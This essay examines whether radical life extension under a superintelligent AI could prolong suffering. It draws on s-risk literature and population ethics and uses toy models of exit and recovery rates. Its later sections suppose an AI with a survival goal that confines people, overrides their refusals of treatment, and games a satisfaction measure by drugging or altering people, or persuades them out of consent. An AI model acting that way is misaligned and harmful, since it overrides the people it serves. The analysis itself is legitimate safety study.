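# Radical life extension under superintelligent control as an amplifier of suffering

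## The question and the ideas it rests on

Radical life extension under superintelligent control is a hypothetical situation in which an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human can stop people from ageing and also controls the conditions they live in. Death limits how much any one person can suffer, because even a very bad life ends within a century or so. The worry is that an AI that could stop ageing could remove that limit, and people caught in a bad outcome might then stay in it for centuries. The same ability would be one of the greatest benefits of an AI that treated people well, so anyone who takes the worry seriously has to weigh it against that benefit.

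Few people have written about how radical life extension under superintelligent control could amplify suffering. Most writing on the dangers of AI is about whether people will survive, with comparatively little about suffering. *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* proposes to fill that gap. Writers who study future suffering usually focus on enormous numbers of new minds, many of them digital, and say much less about people now alive. The argument about long lives under AI control takes ideas and terms from both groups of writers.

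### Stopping ageing

Radical life extension means medicine or technology that removes ageing as a cause of death, so that people could live for centuries or longer. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) takes rejuvenation medicine as its basic case, in which superintelligent AI speeds up biology and medicine, finds cures for diseases, and develops therapies that return old and sick people to youthful health. People would still die of accidents and other causes, at roughly the rate of healthy 20-year-olds today. Bostrom calculates that this would give them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years, compared with the 40 or so years the average person now has left. Häggström's *Full speed ahead* criticises the paper for considering only people alive today, but agrees that an aligned superintelligence would make the prospects for radical life extension excellent.

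Mind uploading is the more extreme case. A computer runs a copy of a person's brain in enough detail that the person, or at least someone with their memories and character, goes on living as software. Bostrom mentions it only in passing, as a route to vastly longer lives if the upload makes periodic backups. Those backups could also make suffering harder to end. An accident or the person's own decision can still destroy a rejuvenated person's body, but an uploaded person may have no such body, and whoever holds the copies can start them again.

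### Who decides

Superintelligence is AI that surpasses human intelligence. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the common expectation that such systems would quickly improve themselves or build better successors, and that humans would then no longer control their development. For a person whose life depends on life-extension treatment, though, whether anyone can overrule the AI matters more than how intelligent it is. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, use Bostrom's word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, and they regard superintelligence as the most likely way for one to form.

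People living under such control are in custody, meaning that an AI or the people who command it decide whether and how they go on living. Even an AI that kept everyone healthy and content would hold them in custody if it alone decided whether their treatment continued. An exit is any way a person can end a life they no longer want, including refusing further life extension. People in custody whose lives go badly have an exit only if the custodian allows one.

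An AI might keep people alive because its goals include human survival or because living people are useful to it. The first possibility leads to the idea of a partially aligned AI. An AI is aligned if its goals match what people value, and partially aligned if its goals contain some of what people value but omit or distort the rest. Gloor (2016) describes a closely related case, which he calls "miserable creatures", in *Suffering-focused AI safety*. Programmers give an AI goals that refer to human-like beings and to the conditions the programmers believe are good for them. Because of a mistake or a loophole, those conditions turn out to be bad for the beings. The AI's goals still reward creating them, so it fills as much of the universe with them as it can.

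Gloor classes this as a near miss, an attempt at alignment that gets most of human values right but fails in a way that causes great suffering. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering describes two near misses. In "SignFlip", an error reverses the sign of the AI's goal, so that a system built to maximise everything humans care about minimises it instead. The essay presents this as a toy example that is hopefully unrealistic, but sign errors do occur. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* cites a low-stakes one at OpenAI, where a bug made a language model maximise outputs that people rated poorly, when researchers had meant to train it to avoid them. In "MisconfiguredMinds", which is milder and perhaps more plausible, people ask for as many happy creatures as possible, but the AI's notion of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the minds it makes suffer from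 something like severe depression or anxiety.

A near miss is not necessarily worse than a complete failure of alignment. An AI that got human values mostly right might avoid the most extreme agony, whereas an indifferent one would have no inhibition about simulating minds in unbearable pain if the computation were useful to it. The essay at Reducing Suffering raises this objection to its own theme and does not settle which is worse. Both of its examples, and Gloor's, concern minds that the AI creates, so they do not show whether the same kind of error could trap people who already exist.

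Some bad outcomes can happen without any technical error. Jon Leighton and David Veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, draw attention to AI that faithfully carries on society's current values, including its indifference to much suffering, and makes them permanent. Such permanence is usually called lock-in, a state of the world that those in control can keep unchanged for a very long time. Without lock-in, people in a bad situation can hope for recovery, meaning that their circumstances improve while they are still alive. A longer life allows more time for recovery, which is one reason the claim that life extension would amplify suffering is less obvious than it looks.

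### Fates worse than extinction

The field closest to this question is the study of suffering risks, or s-risks. In 2002 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Althaus and Gloor objected in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) that this definition groups the end of humanity with a future full of misery, although many people would consider the misery worse. They proposed a separate category for events that bring about "suffering in cosmically significant amounts", and credited Brian Tomasik's 2013 writing with essentially coining the name.

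In their example, an event adds 10^25 unhappy individuals to a future with 10^35 happy ones. The event is an s-risk because the added suffering is immense, but it is not an existential risk because it barely reduces humanity's potential. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead treats s-risks as a special class of existential risk. Sotala, in an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018), said that whether s-risks are existential risks depends on what one takes humanity's "potential" to be.

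Sotala and Gloor take the step that matters most for life extension, and they start with the individual. Most people accept that some fates are worse than death, and there is some evidence that they mean it. In a survey Sotala and Gloor cite, a majority of seriously ill hospital patients rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. The patients were judging imagined conditions, as Sotala and Gloor note, and people who come to live with a disability may judge differently. But some patients choose voluntary euthanasia in countries that permit it. A state worse than death is a condition of life that a person judges, or would judge, worse than being dead.

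Sotala and Gloor then extend the idea of a fate worse than death to civilisations, which can meet a fate worse than extinction. They build on a grid in which Bostrom classified risks by how many people they affect and how severe they are. At the personal level, a stolen car is endurable and death is "terminal". Sotala and Gloor fill in a further degree of severity, "hellish", and give extended torture followed by death as the personal example. At the global level, the matching examples are a thinning ozone layer, human extinction, and a "global hellscape".

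Even in the hellish cell of that grid, the torture ends in death. Radical life extension could prevent that death. Sotala and Gloor consider this elsewhere in their paper, in a passage on cruel societies that might keep criminals alive indefinitely to torture them, but they treat it as one scenario among many and are mainly concerned with the number of minds.

Their definition of an s-risk requires severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. Long bad lives for the people now alive might not meet it. A rough calculation, not taken from either paper, illustrates the gap. Eight billion people living 1,400 years each make about 11 trillion person-years. Sotala and Gloor quote an estimate that one star could support 10^25 minds, and a population of that size would live through 11 trillion person-years in less than a thousandth of a second. A millennium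 of suffering for every living person could therefore be a catastrophe by almost anyone's standards and still be small compared with the outcomes discussed in the s-risk literature. It would have to involve far longer lives or a far larger population to be an s-risk in the strict sense.

### Measuring good and bad lives

Sotala and Gloor use a simple score to explain how a populated world could be worse than an empty one. A predominantly happy life counts as +1, never existing as 0, and a predominantly unhappy life as −1. The total is negative when unhappy lives outnumber happy ones. If it is negative across everyone who will ever live, they call the outcome "pan-generational" net suffering.

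The score counts lives, so it doesn't reflect how long they last. A miserable life scores −1 whether it lasts thirty years or three thousand. To assess life extension, we need to count years and weight each one by its quality: 1 for a good year, 0 for a year neither better nor worse than death, and a negative number for a year worse than death. Health economists use such weights to calculate quality-adjusted life years. Ten years at 0.8 add up to 8, and ten years at −0.5 add up to −5. A weight can be lower than −1, and may need to be much lower for a year of torture.

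People who agree on every weight can still disagree about the sum because they hold different ethical views. On a symmetric view, such as classical utilitarianism, equal amounts of happiness and suffering count equally, so 10^20 happy lives are as good as 10^20 miserable lives are bad. A suffering-focused view gives more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. Althaus and Gloor, in their paper for the Center on Long-Term Risk, use the term "exchange rate" for the amount of happiness needed to make up for a given amount of suffering. On a symmetric view, the rate is one to one, while someone with a suffering-focused view might ask for ten good years to offset one bad year, or might hold that no amount of happiness makes up for torture.

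A person-affecting view concerns whose lives count, and one can hold it with either exchange rate. It counts only what is good or bad for people who exist or will exist anyway, so the happy lives that a longer future might create do not count in favour of that future. The view matters here because life extension happens to people who are already alive. Someone who is unmoved by trillions of hypothetical digital minds for this reason cannot use the same reason to disregard life extension, since the person who stays alive and suffers may be themselves or their children.

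### Four outcomes

Four simplified futures are enough to state the disagreement.

| Outcome | How long people live | Quality weight of those years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary mortality, without superintelligence | some decades more | mostly positive |
| Long good lives | centuries or longer | positive |
| Everyone dies | AI cuts their lives short | none, since no years follow |
| Long bad lives | centuries or longer | negative |

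The baseline is ordinary mortality, which Bostrom puts at 170,000 deaths a day. He hopes superintelligence will bring long good lives. Discussion of AI risk focuses mostly on the death of everyone, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats a loss of control that probably ends in extinction as the default result of building superintelligence soon. Long bad lives are discussed far less often, and Bostrom's model leaves them out because it assigns only positive quality weights. These outcomes could also coexist, with some people living well for a thousand years under the same AI that keeps others in misery.

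The dispute is over how much long bad lives should count against long good ones. It depends partly on probability and partly on the exchange rate, meaning how much happiness it takes to outweigh a given amount of suffering, and the two are easy to confuse. Hardly anyone wants to cause suffering for its own sake, and even the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide, which argues for taking s-risks seriously, grants that the worst of them seem much less likely than human extinction. Althaus and Gloor report that some prominent people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, expected the future to hold a million times as much happiness as suffering. Althaus and Gloor consider that figure far too high, but agree that if happiness and suffering are weighted equally, happiness will probably come out ahead, perhaps by a lot. These guesses are about all minds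 across the whole future, so they do not settle the odds for a person alive today who would no longer die of old age.

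## How a longer life multiplies suffering, and when it does not

Someone whose life has become worse than death can leave that condition by dying of an accident, an illness or old age, by taking an exit, or by recovering. The only direct effect of stopping ageing is to lower the chance of dying, so how much suffering it adds depends on how likely exit and recovery are.

### Three rates

The following numerical model is only an illustration. It does not come from the literature, and its main figures are invented, apart from the two life expectancies. Let m be the mortality hazard, here the chance per year of dying from anything except a deliberate exit. Let e be the yearly rate at which people take such an exit, and r the yearly rate at which they recover. If all three stay constant, the bad condition lasts 1/(m + e + r) years on average.

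Suppose a prison camp receives one new prisoner a year and loses 5% of its prisoners each year to deaths, exits and releases, which occur at yearly rates m, e and r. The camp fills until it holds 20 people, because 5% of 20 is one, which matches the yearly arrivals. The average stay is then 20 years, or 1/0.05. The chance that a prisoner leaves by release is r/(m + e + r), the share of releases among all departures.

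At an annual rate of 0.2, about 18% of people leave within a year rather than 20%, because those who leave in January are no longer there to leave in June. *Burden of epilepsy in rural Kenya measured in disability-adjusted life years* uses the same conversion between rates and percentages for remission.

The model's structure is standard in epidemiology. DisMod II, a disease-modelling program from the World Health Organization, uses rates of remission, death from the disease and death from other causes. *The burden of neurological impairments and disability in older children* sets remission to zero for four kinds of impairment that usually last for life. *The Burden of Trachoma in South Sudan* similarly assumes that blindness from trachoma, an eye infection, ends only at death. These assumptions concern how long a condition lasts, not whether life with it is bad.

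We can use Bostrom's figures for remaining life expectancy, which are 40 years today and 1,400 years without ageing. If the risk of death stays constant over time, these correspond to hazard rates of 0.025 and about 0.0007 a year.

| Exit and recovery combined (e + r, per year) | Bad years if life expectancy is 40 | Bad years if life expectancy is 1,400 | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 1.1-fold |
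| 0.1 | 8.0 | 9.9 | 1.2-fold |
| 0.01 | 28.6 | 93.3 | 3.3-fold |
| 0.001 | 38.5 | 583 | 15-fold |
| 0 | 40 | 1,400 | 35-fold |

If people can neither leave nor recover, the condition lasts as long as they live, and the longer life increases suffering 35-fold. If they can leave, suffering barely grows. With an exit rate e of 0.2 per year and a recovery rate r of zero, its average duration rises from 4.4 years to 5.0. Extending life further would make almost no difference, because the average can never exceed 1/(e + r), which is 5 years here even for people who could not die by accident.

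Recovery affects the outcome more than exit does, because the person is still alive afterwards. With r at 0.1 and no exit, life extension lengthens the bad condition from 8.0 to 9.9 years on average, but raises the chance of recovering before death from 80% to 99%. If the recovery lasts, the average person gains 1.9 more bad years and about 1,358 more good ones.

Longevity greatly amplifies suffering only where exit and recovery are both nearly impossible. Life extension at least doubles the number of bad years only if the combined rate of exit and recovery is below about 2.4% a year, an average wait of more than 40 years for one or the other. A tenfold increase requires a rate below 0.2%, or an average wait of more than about 500 years.

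Assuming constant mortality exaggerates how soon ordinary death would end the bad condition. Most middle-aged people will not die in the next ten years. For someone certain to die exactly 40 years from now, with r at 0.1, the bad condition already lasts 9.8 years on average, and life extension raises that to 9.9. Even the small increases in the table are therefore probably overestimates for most adults.

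Bad conditions also tend to kill people, however, and preventing those deaths would make life extension multiply suffering more. The trachoma researchers assumed that people blinded by the disease died at 2.5 times the usual rate. If misery raised mortality by as much, someone who could not escape it would today suffer for 16 years instead of 40. A custodian that kept them as healthy as everyone else would multiply their suffering by almost 90. A condition can also end by turning into a worse one, as when a trachoma patient with low vision goes blind. The model omits this and treats every bad year as equally bad, although people may adapt or deteriorate over centuries.

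Rates will also differ from person to person, and a few people could account for most of the harm. Suppose 99 out of 100 people recover at a rate of 0.1 and the other person can neither exit nor recover. That person accounts for about 5% of the group's bad years if everyone lives 40 years, and more than half if everyone lives 1,400 years.

### Why control matters

At present it is hard to keep both exit and recovery near zero for long. Guards can prevent suicides, but they cannot stop prisoners from ageing, and sooner or later regimes fall and rulers die. Life extension might weaken the hope that a ruler's death will bring relief. Commenters discussing *Against immortality*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, debated whether work against ageing should wait because of the risk from dictators. One worried that dictators would incite violence against the people they saw as threats. Another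 objected that waiting 200 years would condemn billions of people to lives of about 80 years, and wanted to be convinced that the delay would make totalitarian lock-in less likely.

The model partly supports the worry. If a tyrant's subjects recover only when he dies, and he has 20 years left on average, a subject with a life expectancy of 40 years would suffer for about 13 years on average. If neither of them aged and each had a life expectancy of 1,400 years, the average would be 700 years. Suffering would last more than 50 times as long, although the subject's life expectancy would be only 35 times as long, because the treatment lowers the recovery rate as well as the death rate.

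An ageless dictator would still depend on soldiers and officials, who can desert or kill him. A superintelligent AI might need no human staff and have no natural lifespan. It could supply the treatment that lowers m, stop anyone from refusing it, and prevent rescue and revolt, which would bring e and r close to zero as well. No human captor has been able to do all of this. But the same abilities could also raise r enormously, for instance by curing depression or chronic pain that no doctor can now treat. The model shows why control by a superintelligence could greatly prolong or shorten suffering, but we can't use it to predict which would happen.

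### Does the argument condemn all medicine?

A common reply to the worry about long bad lives is that it applies equally to any treatment that keeps people alive. An antimalarial drug, for example, gives a child decades in which something terrible could happen. If the chance of a bad future is a reason not to stop ageing, it also seems to be a reason not to hand out antimalarials, or even not to have children, and hardly anyone accepts those conclusions.

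In the model, with r at 0.1, a treatment that raises life expectancy from 40 to 50 years lengthens a bad condition from 8.0 to 8.3 years and gives the patient 9.7 more good years. Someone with no way out would suffer for 50 years instead of 40. That is a real harm, but it increases suffering by a quarter, while stopping ageing would result in 35 times as much. Medicine also tends to raise the recovery rate, since pain and illness are among the things that make lives bad. Patients can usually stop taking it, too.

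The objection is right about ordinary circumstances. As long as people can refuse treatment and have a decent chance that things will improve, stopping ageing is like the antimalarial drug on a larger scale, and the worry about suffering is weak in both cases. But saving a life already makes things worse in some cases. When a doctor revives a prisoner so that torturers can continue, most people would condemn the doctor without condemning emergency medicine. The prisoner cannot refuse treatment and has little hope that things will improve. Ageless people in the custody of a hostile or badly designed AI could be in the same position for much longer.

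Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, makes a related point about humanity as a whole. Securing a long happy future requires both reducing the risk of extinction and making that future happy. Efforts to do this might lengthen the future without improving it, so they also raise the chance of a long miserable one. A longer life or future is worth having only if something else keeps it from being bad. Pettigrew's point is not an argument for extinction, just as the model is not an argument for ageing.

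### The same misery in fewer lives

How long each person suffers is a separate question from how much suffering there is in total. A controller that wants N miserable people at all times can replace those who die, so over T years it produces N × T person-years of misery, however long each person lives. With 1,000 people at a time over 1,400 years, the total is 1.4 million person-years. That total is spread over 35,000 people if each suffers for 40 years, or 1,000 people if each suffers for all 1,400.

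Longevity matters even less if the controller can copy minds. Thirty-five copies of one person, all suffering at the same time for 40 years, add up to the same 1,400 years of suffering. In s-risk scenarios where an AI creates enormous numbers of minds, the total depends on how many it can run at once and how long it keeps running them, and hardly at all on how long any single mind lives.

Longer lives do increase total suffering if the controller cannot or will not replace the dead. Its goals might refer to particular people, for example, or there might be no more births. If it trapped eight billion people and replaced none, 40-year lives would produce 320 billion person-years of misery, and 1,400-year lives about 11 trillion. On a person-affecting view, it also matters a great deal whether the controller prolongs lives or replaces people. The prolonged misery of people now alive counts in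 full, but on a strict version of the view it is hard to explain what is wrong with creating miserable replacements who would not otherwise have existed.

In the remaining case, the total years of suffering are fixed. Is it worse for one person to suffer for 1,400 years than for 35 people to suffer for 40 years each?

Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem for happy lives. In *Life Extension versus Replacement*, Arrhenius (2008) compares two worlds in which each year of life is equally good. In one, five billion people live for 100 years, and then another five billion live for 100 years. In the other, the original five billion live for 200 years and nobody replaces them. Hedonistic total utilitarianism, which adds up pleasure and pain, ranks the two worlds as equal. It also implies that 35 lives of 40 years are as bad as one life of 1,400 years if every year is equally miserable.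 On this view, longevity does no extra harm when a controller would replace the dead anyway.

Many people think it is better to extend a happy life than to create a new one. In *Extension and replacement*, Masny (2025) defends a version of this view but says a fully compelling justification is hard to find in the literature. Arrhenius examines two theories that would both support the view, but they give opposite answers about whether it is worse to extend a miserable life or to create a new miserable one.

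John Broome's critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed positive amount, the critical level, from the welfare of every life before adding the lives up. It therefore ranks an outcome higher when the same total happiness or misery is concentrated in fewer lives. If the critical level is 20 and a miserable year counts as −1, one life of 1,400 bad years scores −1,420, while 35 lives of 40 bad years score −2,100. Even a single life of 2,000 bad years would score higher than the 35 lives, at −2,020. Arrhenius notes this ranking in favor of long lives of horrible suffering, and expects anyone who gives extra weight to suffering or to the worse off to find it unacceptable.

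Arrhenius calls the other theory Comparativism. It says that an outcome is worse if people in it are worse off than they could have been, and that nobody is harmed by never being born. This favours extending happy lives over replacing them with new ones, because only the person who dies early loses something. For miserable lives it favours replacement. Someone who suffers for 1,400 years would have been better off dying after 40, so the theory counts keeping them alive as a harm. The replacements exist in only one of the two outcomes, so it does not count them as worse off than they could have been. Comparativism captures part of what is frightening about custody, that someone keeps a person alive who would be better off dead. But it gives less weight to the equal misery of the replacements, which is hard to accept. Arrhenius rejects both theories.

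The simplest case against concentrating suffering comes from prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. In *How much life does a man need?*, Lewis expresses this view as V = ΣG(f), where f is a person's lifetime welfare and G always rises with f, but less and less steeply. An extra good year therefore adds less value to a life that already contains many. Since the universe can support only a finite amount of life, Lewis concludes that it would be better to have more people living shorter lives, and that life extension is immoral.

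Lewis writes about lives worth living, but the formula can be extended to lives with welfare below zero. The curve gets steeper as these lives get worse, so each additional bad year counts for more than the one before. The choice of G determines how much more. If a life's badness is proportional to the number of bad years raised to the power of 1.5, one life of 1,400 bad years is about six times as bad as 35 lives of 40 bad years each, taken together.

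The result depends on measuring welfare over whole lives. If priority goes to whoever is worse off at a given moment, the thousandth year of misery counts the same as the first, and it makes no difference whether the suffering is concentrated in one life. Lewis prefers the whole-life measure because a moment-by-moment measure could put a frail 120-year-old ahead of a ten-year-old for scarce life-saving treatment. The whole-life measure also seems better suited to custody. A thousand years of misery is so bad partly because the same person has lived through all of it.

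Other philosophers doubt that burdens on different people add up. Larry Temkin has proposed that it is generally better to spread a burden over a vast number of people, so that each bears relatively little, than to put even a smaller total on a few. Clark and Pummer criticise this principle in *Each-We Dilemmas and Effective Altruism*. The principle would favour one bad day for each of 511,000 people over 1,400 bad years for one person, although the number of bad days is the same. It is unclear whether it would also favour 40 bad years for each of 35 people, because 40 years of misery is not a small burden.

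Spreading also stops helping when there are too many burdens to spread. In Temkin's own example, a rescuer saves a drowning child but slightly pollutes the water that a million people drink. If 30,000 rescuers do the same, the pollution becomes a serious burden on everyone. Something similar would happen if an AI condemned 511,000 people to 1,400 years of misery each and someone divided every sentence equally among them, one day per person. Each step would look like an improvement by Temkin's principle, but everyone would still end up suffering for 1,400 years.

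Clark and Pummer's main objection is that the principle conflicts with impartiality. They imagine ten people at welfare levels from 1 to 10. A change raises nine of them by 2 and drops the person at 10 down to 2. The levels now run from 2 to 11, so every position from worst off to best off is one level higher than before. If it doesn't matter who occupies which level, the change must be an improvement, yet Temkin's principle counts against it because one person suffers a large loss. The objection seems strong, but it doesn't affect prioritarianism, because a person with 1,400 bad years is worse off than anyone with 40, whoever they are.

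A more moderate position adds burdens together only when each is serious enough to compare with the burden on the other side. Van Gils discusses one version, the Relevance View, as an option for followers of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. On this view, no number of single bad days would outweigh one person's 1,400 years. Forty bad years are presumably serious enough to compare, so the number of people who suffer them would matter. John Taurek argued that the numbers should not count at all, and *Outline of a taxonomy of approaches to aggregation* describes his paper as the best-known defence of a position with few philosophical defenders. If he is right, the 35 shorter periods of misery do not add up to a larger harm, because no one lives through all of them as one person lives through the 1,400 years.

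Even that contrast depends on suffering adding up within a single life. Temkin (2009), in *Aggregation within lives*, argues that it sometimes doesn't, and this matters most when the misery is mild. At a quality weight of −0.01, 1,400 years add up to −14, which is worse than one year of torture at −10. Anyone who trusts the sum would have to choose the torture, but someone who thinks that small harms don't always accumulate into a great one could choose the long, slightly bad life and deny that its length alone makes it a horror. This reasoning is much harder to apply to 1,400 years of agony.

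## An AI whose goals include human survival

A superintelligent AI that could hold people in a bad condition for centuries would still need a reason to keep them alive. One possible reason is a survival term, a part of the AI's goals that rewards human beings staying alive, whatever their lives are like. Programmers might write one deliberately as a precaution against extinction, or an AI might acquire one in training from the many texts and human ratings in which death is the thing to avoid. In an AI with modest abilities, a survival term would mostly do good because medicine would be about the only way to satisfy it, but a more powerful AI would have other ways.

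### From medicine to confinement

Suppose an AI is very good at finding the actions that score highest by its goals, and it has a goal of human survival that no other goal competes with. Illness and ageing cause most deaths, so the AI cures them first. Accidents and violence then cause most of the remaining deaths, and the AI can prevent nearly all of these by keeping people away from roads, mountains and one another. Some people would still die by stopping their treatment or killing themselves. Chosen deaths lower the AI's score as much as any others, so it prevents them too.

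The following table gives illustrative numbers for these steps. Only the life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years used to calculate them come from Bostrom. The other inputs are assumptions that 1 in 5,000 ageless people stops treatment each year, that confinement prevents 99% of accidents and violence, and that coercion prevents 99% of refusals. The calculation leaves out the decades someone might live after stopping treatment.

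| What the AI prevents | Yearly chance of death | Life expectancy | Refusals as a share of deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 2.5% | 40 years | not counted |
| Illness and ageing | 0.09% | about 1,100 years | 22% |
| Also most accidents and violence | 0.02% | about 4,800 years | 97% |
| Also most refusals | 0.0009% | about 109,000 years | 22% |

Once people are safely indoors, nearly everyone who dies has chosen to. Preventing these deaths adds more than 100,000 years to the average life, far more than curing every disease did. A strong optimiser therefore has the most to gain from preventing people from choosing death after it has already confined them.

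Confined people would probably refuse treatment more often, though. If 1 in 500 refused each year and the AI could not stop them, confinement would cut life expectancy from 1,100 years to about 500. That AI would keep people alive longer by leaving them free, or by making their confinement pleasant enough that they wanted to stay. So the survival term is dangerous mainly in an AI that can overrule refusals.

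An AI's other goals can make things worse. In the discussion under *Pessimistic Shard Theory*, an online essay about AIs with a mixture of motives, its author imagines an AI with three drives. It prevents deaths that are about to happen, and it makes diamonds and gains power when it can. The AI works out that it would get more diamonds and more power if people had no arms or legs. Fewer people would also die, because they would be less likely to get into fights or jump off bridges. None of the AI's drives concerns how people feel about this, so it removes their arms and legs.

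One commenter objected that an AI this advanced could surely abolish hunger and disease, leaving little to suffer from besides boredom and existential dread. Another thought that if the only remaining problem were the AI's opposition to euthanasia, the real danger would be long past. Both objections seem reasonable for an AI that also wants people to be well, but the AI with the diamonds doesn't want that. It would relieve pain only when the pain shortened lives, and once it controlled people's bodies closely enough, hardly any pain would.

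An AI whose only goal for humans is their survival would not obviously make them suffer. Unconscious people can't fight, fall or refuse treatment, and they probably need fewer resources. If permanent sedation counts as staying alive, the AI's best plan might be to sedate everyone. Each year of sedation would have a quality weight of about 0, so this would be roughly as bad as everyone's death, but it would not amplify suffering. The AI would amplify suffering only if it had a reason to keep people awake, such as a definition of "alive" that requires normal brain activity, or a use for people who can think and work.

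### Three goals for one patient

Adding welfare to the goal is the obvious remedy, and how well it works depends on what the AI rewards. Anna, a hypothetical patient, is 82 and has a failing heart. An AI cures her heart and stops her ageing. Three hundred years later, she has had enough and wants to stop the treatment.

If the AI gets one point for each year Anna lives and no points for anything else, it will stop her from climbing mountains as soon as it takes charge, because a fall could kill her. It also won't let her stop the treatment, whatever her reasons, since they don't affect its score.

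Suppose the AI also gets up to 10 points a year according to how satisfied Anna says she is. This is a measurable stand-in for welfare, and at first it helps her. She reports higher satisfaction when she climbs, so the AI may accept some risk for the extra points. But a strong optimiser will look for easier ways to get a 10. It could drug her, threaten her, or alter her brain so that she says she is satisfied while feeling something else. The depressed minds in the MisconfiguredMinds scenario result from a similar gap between what the AI counts as happiness and what happiness is.

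Anna would be stuck even if she always answered honestly. The satisfaction scale starts at 0, so another year of life never lowers the AI's score, and the AI never has a reason to let her die, however miserable she becomes. It earns 1,000 points for a thousand years in which she reports no satisfaction, but 990 for 90 years of perfect satisfaction.

Now suppose the AI counts Anna's actual welfare, treating years worse than death as negative, and must accept any free and fully informed refusal she makes. She can climb if she thinks the risk is worth it, and stop when she wants to. This is much closer to what most people would want. Its weak point is consent, because an AI far better than any human at persuasion could talk Anna out of her refusal without lying. It would then be hard to say whether she had still decided freely.

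A separate reward for survival can also distort a goal that measures welfare perfectly. Suppose the AI gets one point for each year of Anna's life plus the quality weight of that year, and isn't bound by her consent. If her life has a weight of −0.5, she is worse off than dead, but the AI still gains half a point a year. Over a thousand years it scores +500, while her total welfare is −500. It would keep her alive at any weight above −1. The larger the survival reward, the worse a life has to become before the AI will let it end.

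Including welfare in the goal also makes one rare kind of accident much worse. If a bug reverses the sign of a goal that rewards only survival, the AI tries to kill everyone but gains nothing from their suffering. With a goal that rewards survival and welfare together, the same bug makes the AI gain from every year with a quality weight below −1, so it would make Anna's life as bad as possible and prolong it.

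### Some humans, everyone, or as many years as possible

"Human survival" can also mean several things, and only some of them lead to very long lives.

| What the AI's goal requires | Who lives | Does it call for very long lives? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 1,000 humans are always alive | A guarded population that can have children | No |
| Nobody now alive ever dies | Today's eight billion people | Yes |
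| As many years of human life as possible | As many people as the AI can support | Only if extending a life is cheaper than starting one |
| As few human deaths as possible | People alive today, and perhaps nobody new | Yes |
| The AI never kills anyone | Whoever has not died of something else | No |

A programmer worried about extinction would naturally give an AI the goal of keeping at least some humans alive. If the minimum were 1,000 people, the AI could abandon nearly everyone else. It could never be certain that the number would stay above the minimum, so it would keep adding guards, walls and spare people. But it would not need any particular person to survive. Its captives could grow old and die as long as others replaced them, and it might even let them refuse treatment.

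An AI that maximised years lived would try to increase the human population far beyond its current size, like the AI in Gloor's "miserable creatures" scenario. It would extend old lives or start new ones, whichever took fewer resources per year of life. An AI that minimised deaths could instead do best by preventing all further births, because every new child is another person who might die.

Goals about preventing deaths lead an AI to hold particular people for as long as possible, because these goals apply to individuals. They also sound the most humane. A rule against letting anyone die gives an AI a reason to hold the same person for a hundred thousand years, while a rule that 1,000 people must always exist does not, even though the first rule seems kinder.

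### Getting survival right and the rest wrong

Developers are unlikely to build a superintelligence that cares only about survival. They are more likely to aim for the full range of human values and get only some of them right. A common argument is that survival is the value they are most likely to get right, because it is a much easier target than flourishing. An AI can obey an order to keep humans alive while keeping them in unbearable conditions. *Pessimistic Shard Theory* contains a blunter version of the argument, that once humans are around, most of the things an AI could do to them are bad.

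Human survival is by definition at least as likely as human flourishing, because people can't flourish without surviving. The argument depends on how often an AI would achieve survival without flourishing. We can't estimate that by counting the possible bad worlds, because training an AI is nothing like picking a world at random. Many of the worlds in that count also contain little suffering. For example, people who were kept sedated would not be flourishing, but they would not be in pain.

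The essay takes its name from shard theory, which holds that training gives an AI many separate drives, or "shards", that compete to shape what it does. Some researchers find this encouraging, since concern for humans would probably be among the drives. The essay predicts that this concern will be shallow. Its author and readers were most convinced by the example of how people treat dying parents. Children who care too much to end a parent's life may still leave the parent to suffer in a bad institution, because they don't care enough to give up work or leisure.

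A commenter replied that most such harm comes from failing to see the consequences of our actions, so a smarter agent would cause less of it. The essay anticipates this objection. An agent that finds its principles lead to cruelty can change what it does or decide that it doesn't mind the cruelty, and people do both. Intelligence alone doesn't determine which it will do. The comparison with dying parents is weaker on another point, because good care is expensive for a family but would take almost none of a superintelligence's resources.

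If survival without welfare is possible, alignment research could make it more likely before making it less likely. Brian Tomasik, in his essay on near misses at Reducing Suffering, compares this to the Laffer curve, on which a government collects no tax revenue at a rate of 0% or 100% and the most somewhere in between. Without any alignment research, an AI might pursue something like paperclips, and there would be almost no risk of a near miss because nobody had aimed at human values. With perfect research, the AI would be fully aligned. Between these extremes, the risk rises to a peak and then falls.

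Tomasik gives no figures, but a toy model shows how such a peak could arise. If an AI has a probability x of getting survival right and, independently, the same probability of getting welfare right, then the probability that people survive without good lives is x(1 − x), which is highest when x is 1/2.

| Chance of getting each right | Everyone dies | People survive without welfare | People survive and live well |
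| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% | 81% |

The probability of survival without welfare has a higher peak if survival is the easier target. It is already about 39% with a 58% chance of getting survival right and a 33% chance of getting welfare right.

Going from 10% to 50% in the table raises the chance of survival without welfare by 16 percentage points and the chance of good lives by 24. Someone with a symmetric view would probably accept that, while someone with a strongly suffering-focused view might not. But the model assumes that survival and welfare are independent, and they may well not be. An AI that properly understood why people want to live would presumably understand that they want to live well. The more closely survival and welfare go together, the lower the peak chance of survival without welfare.

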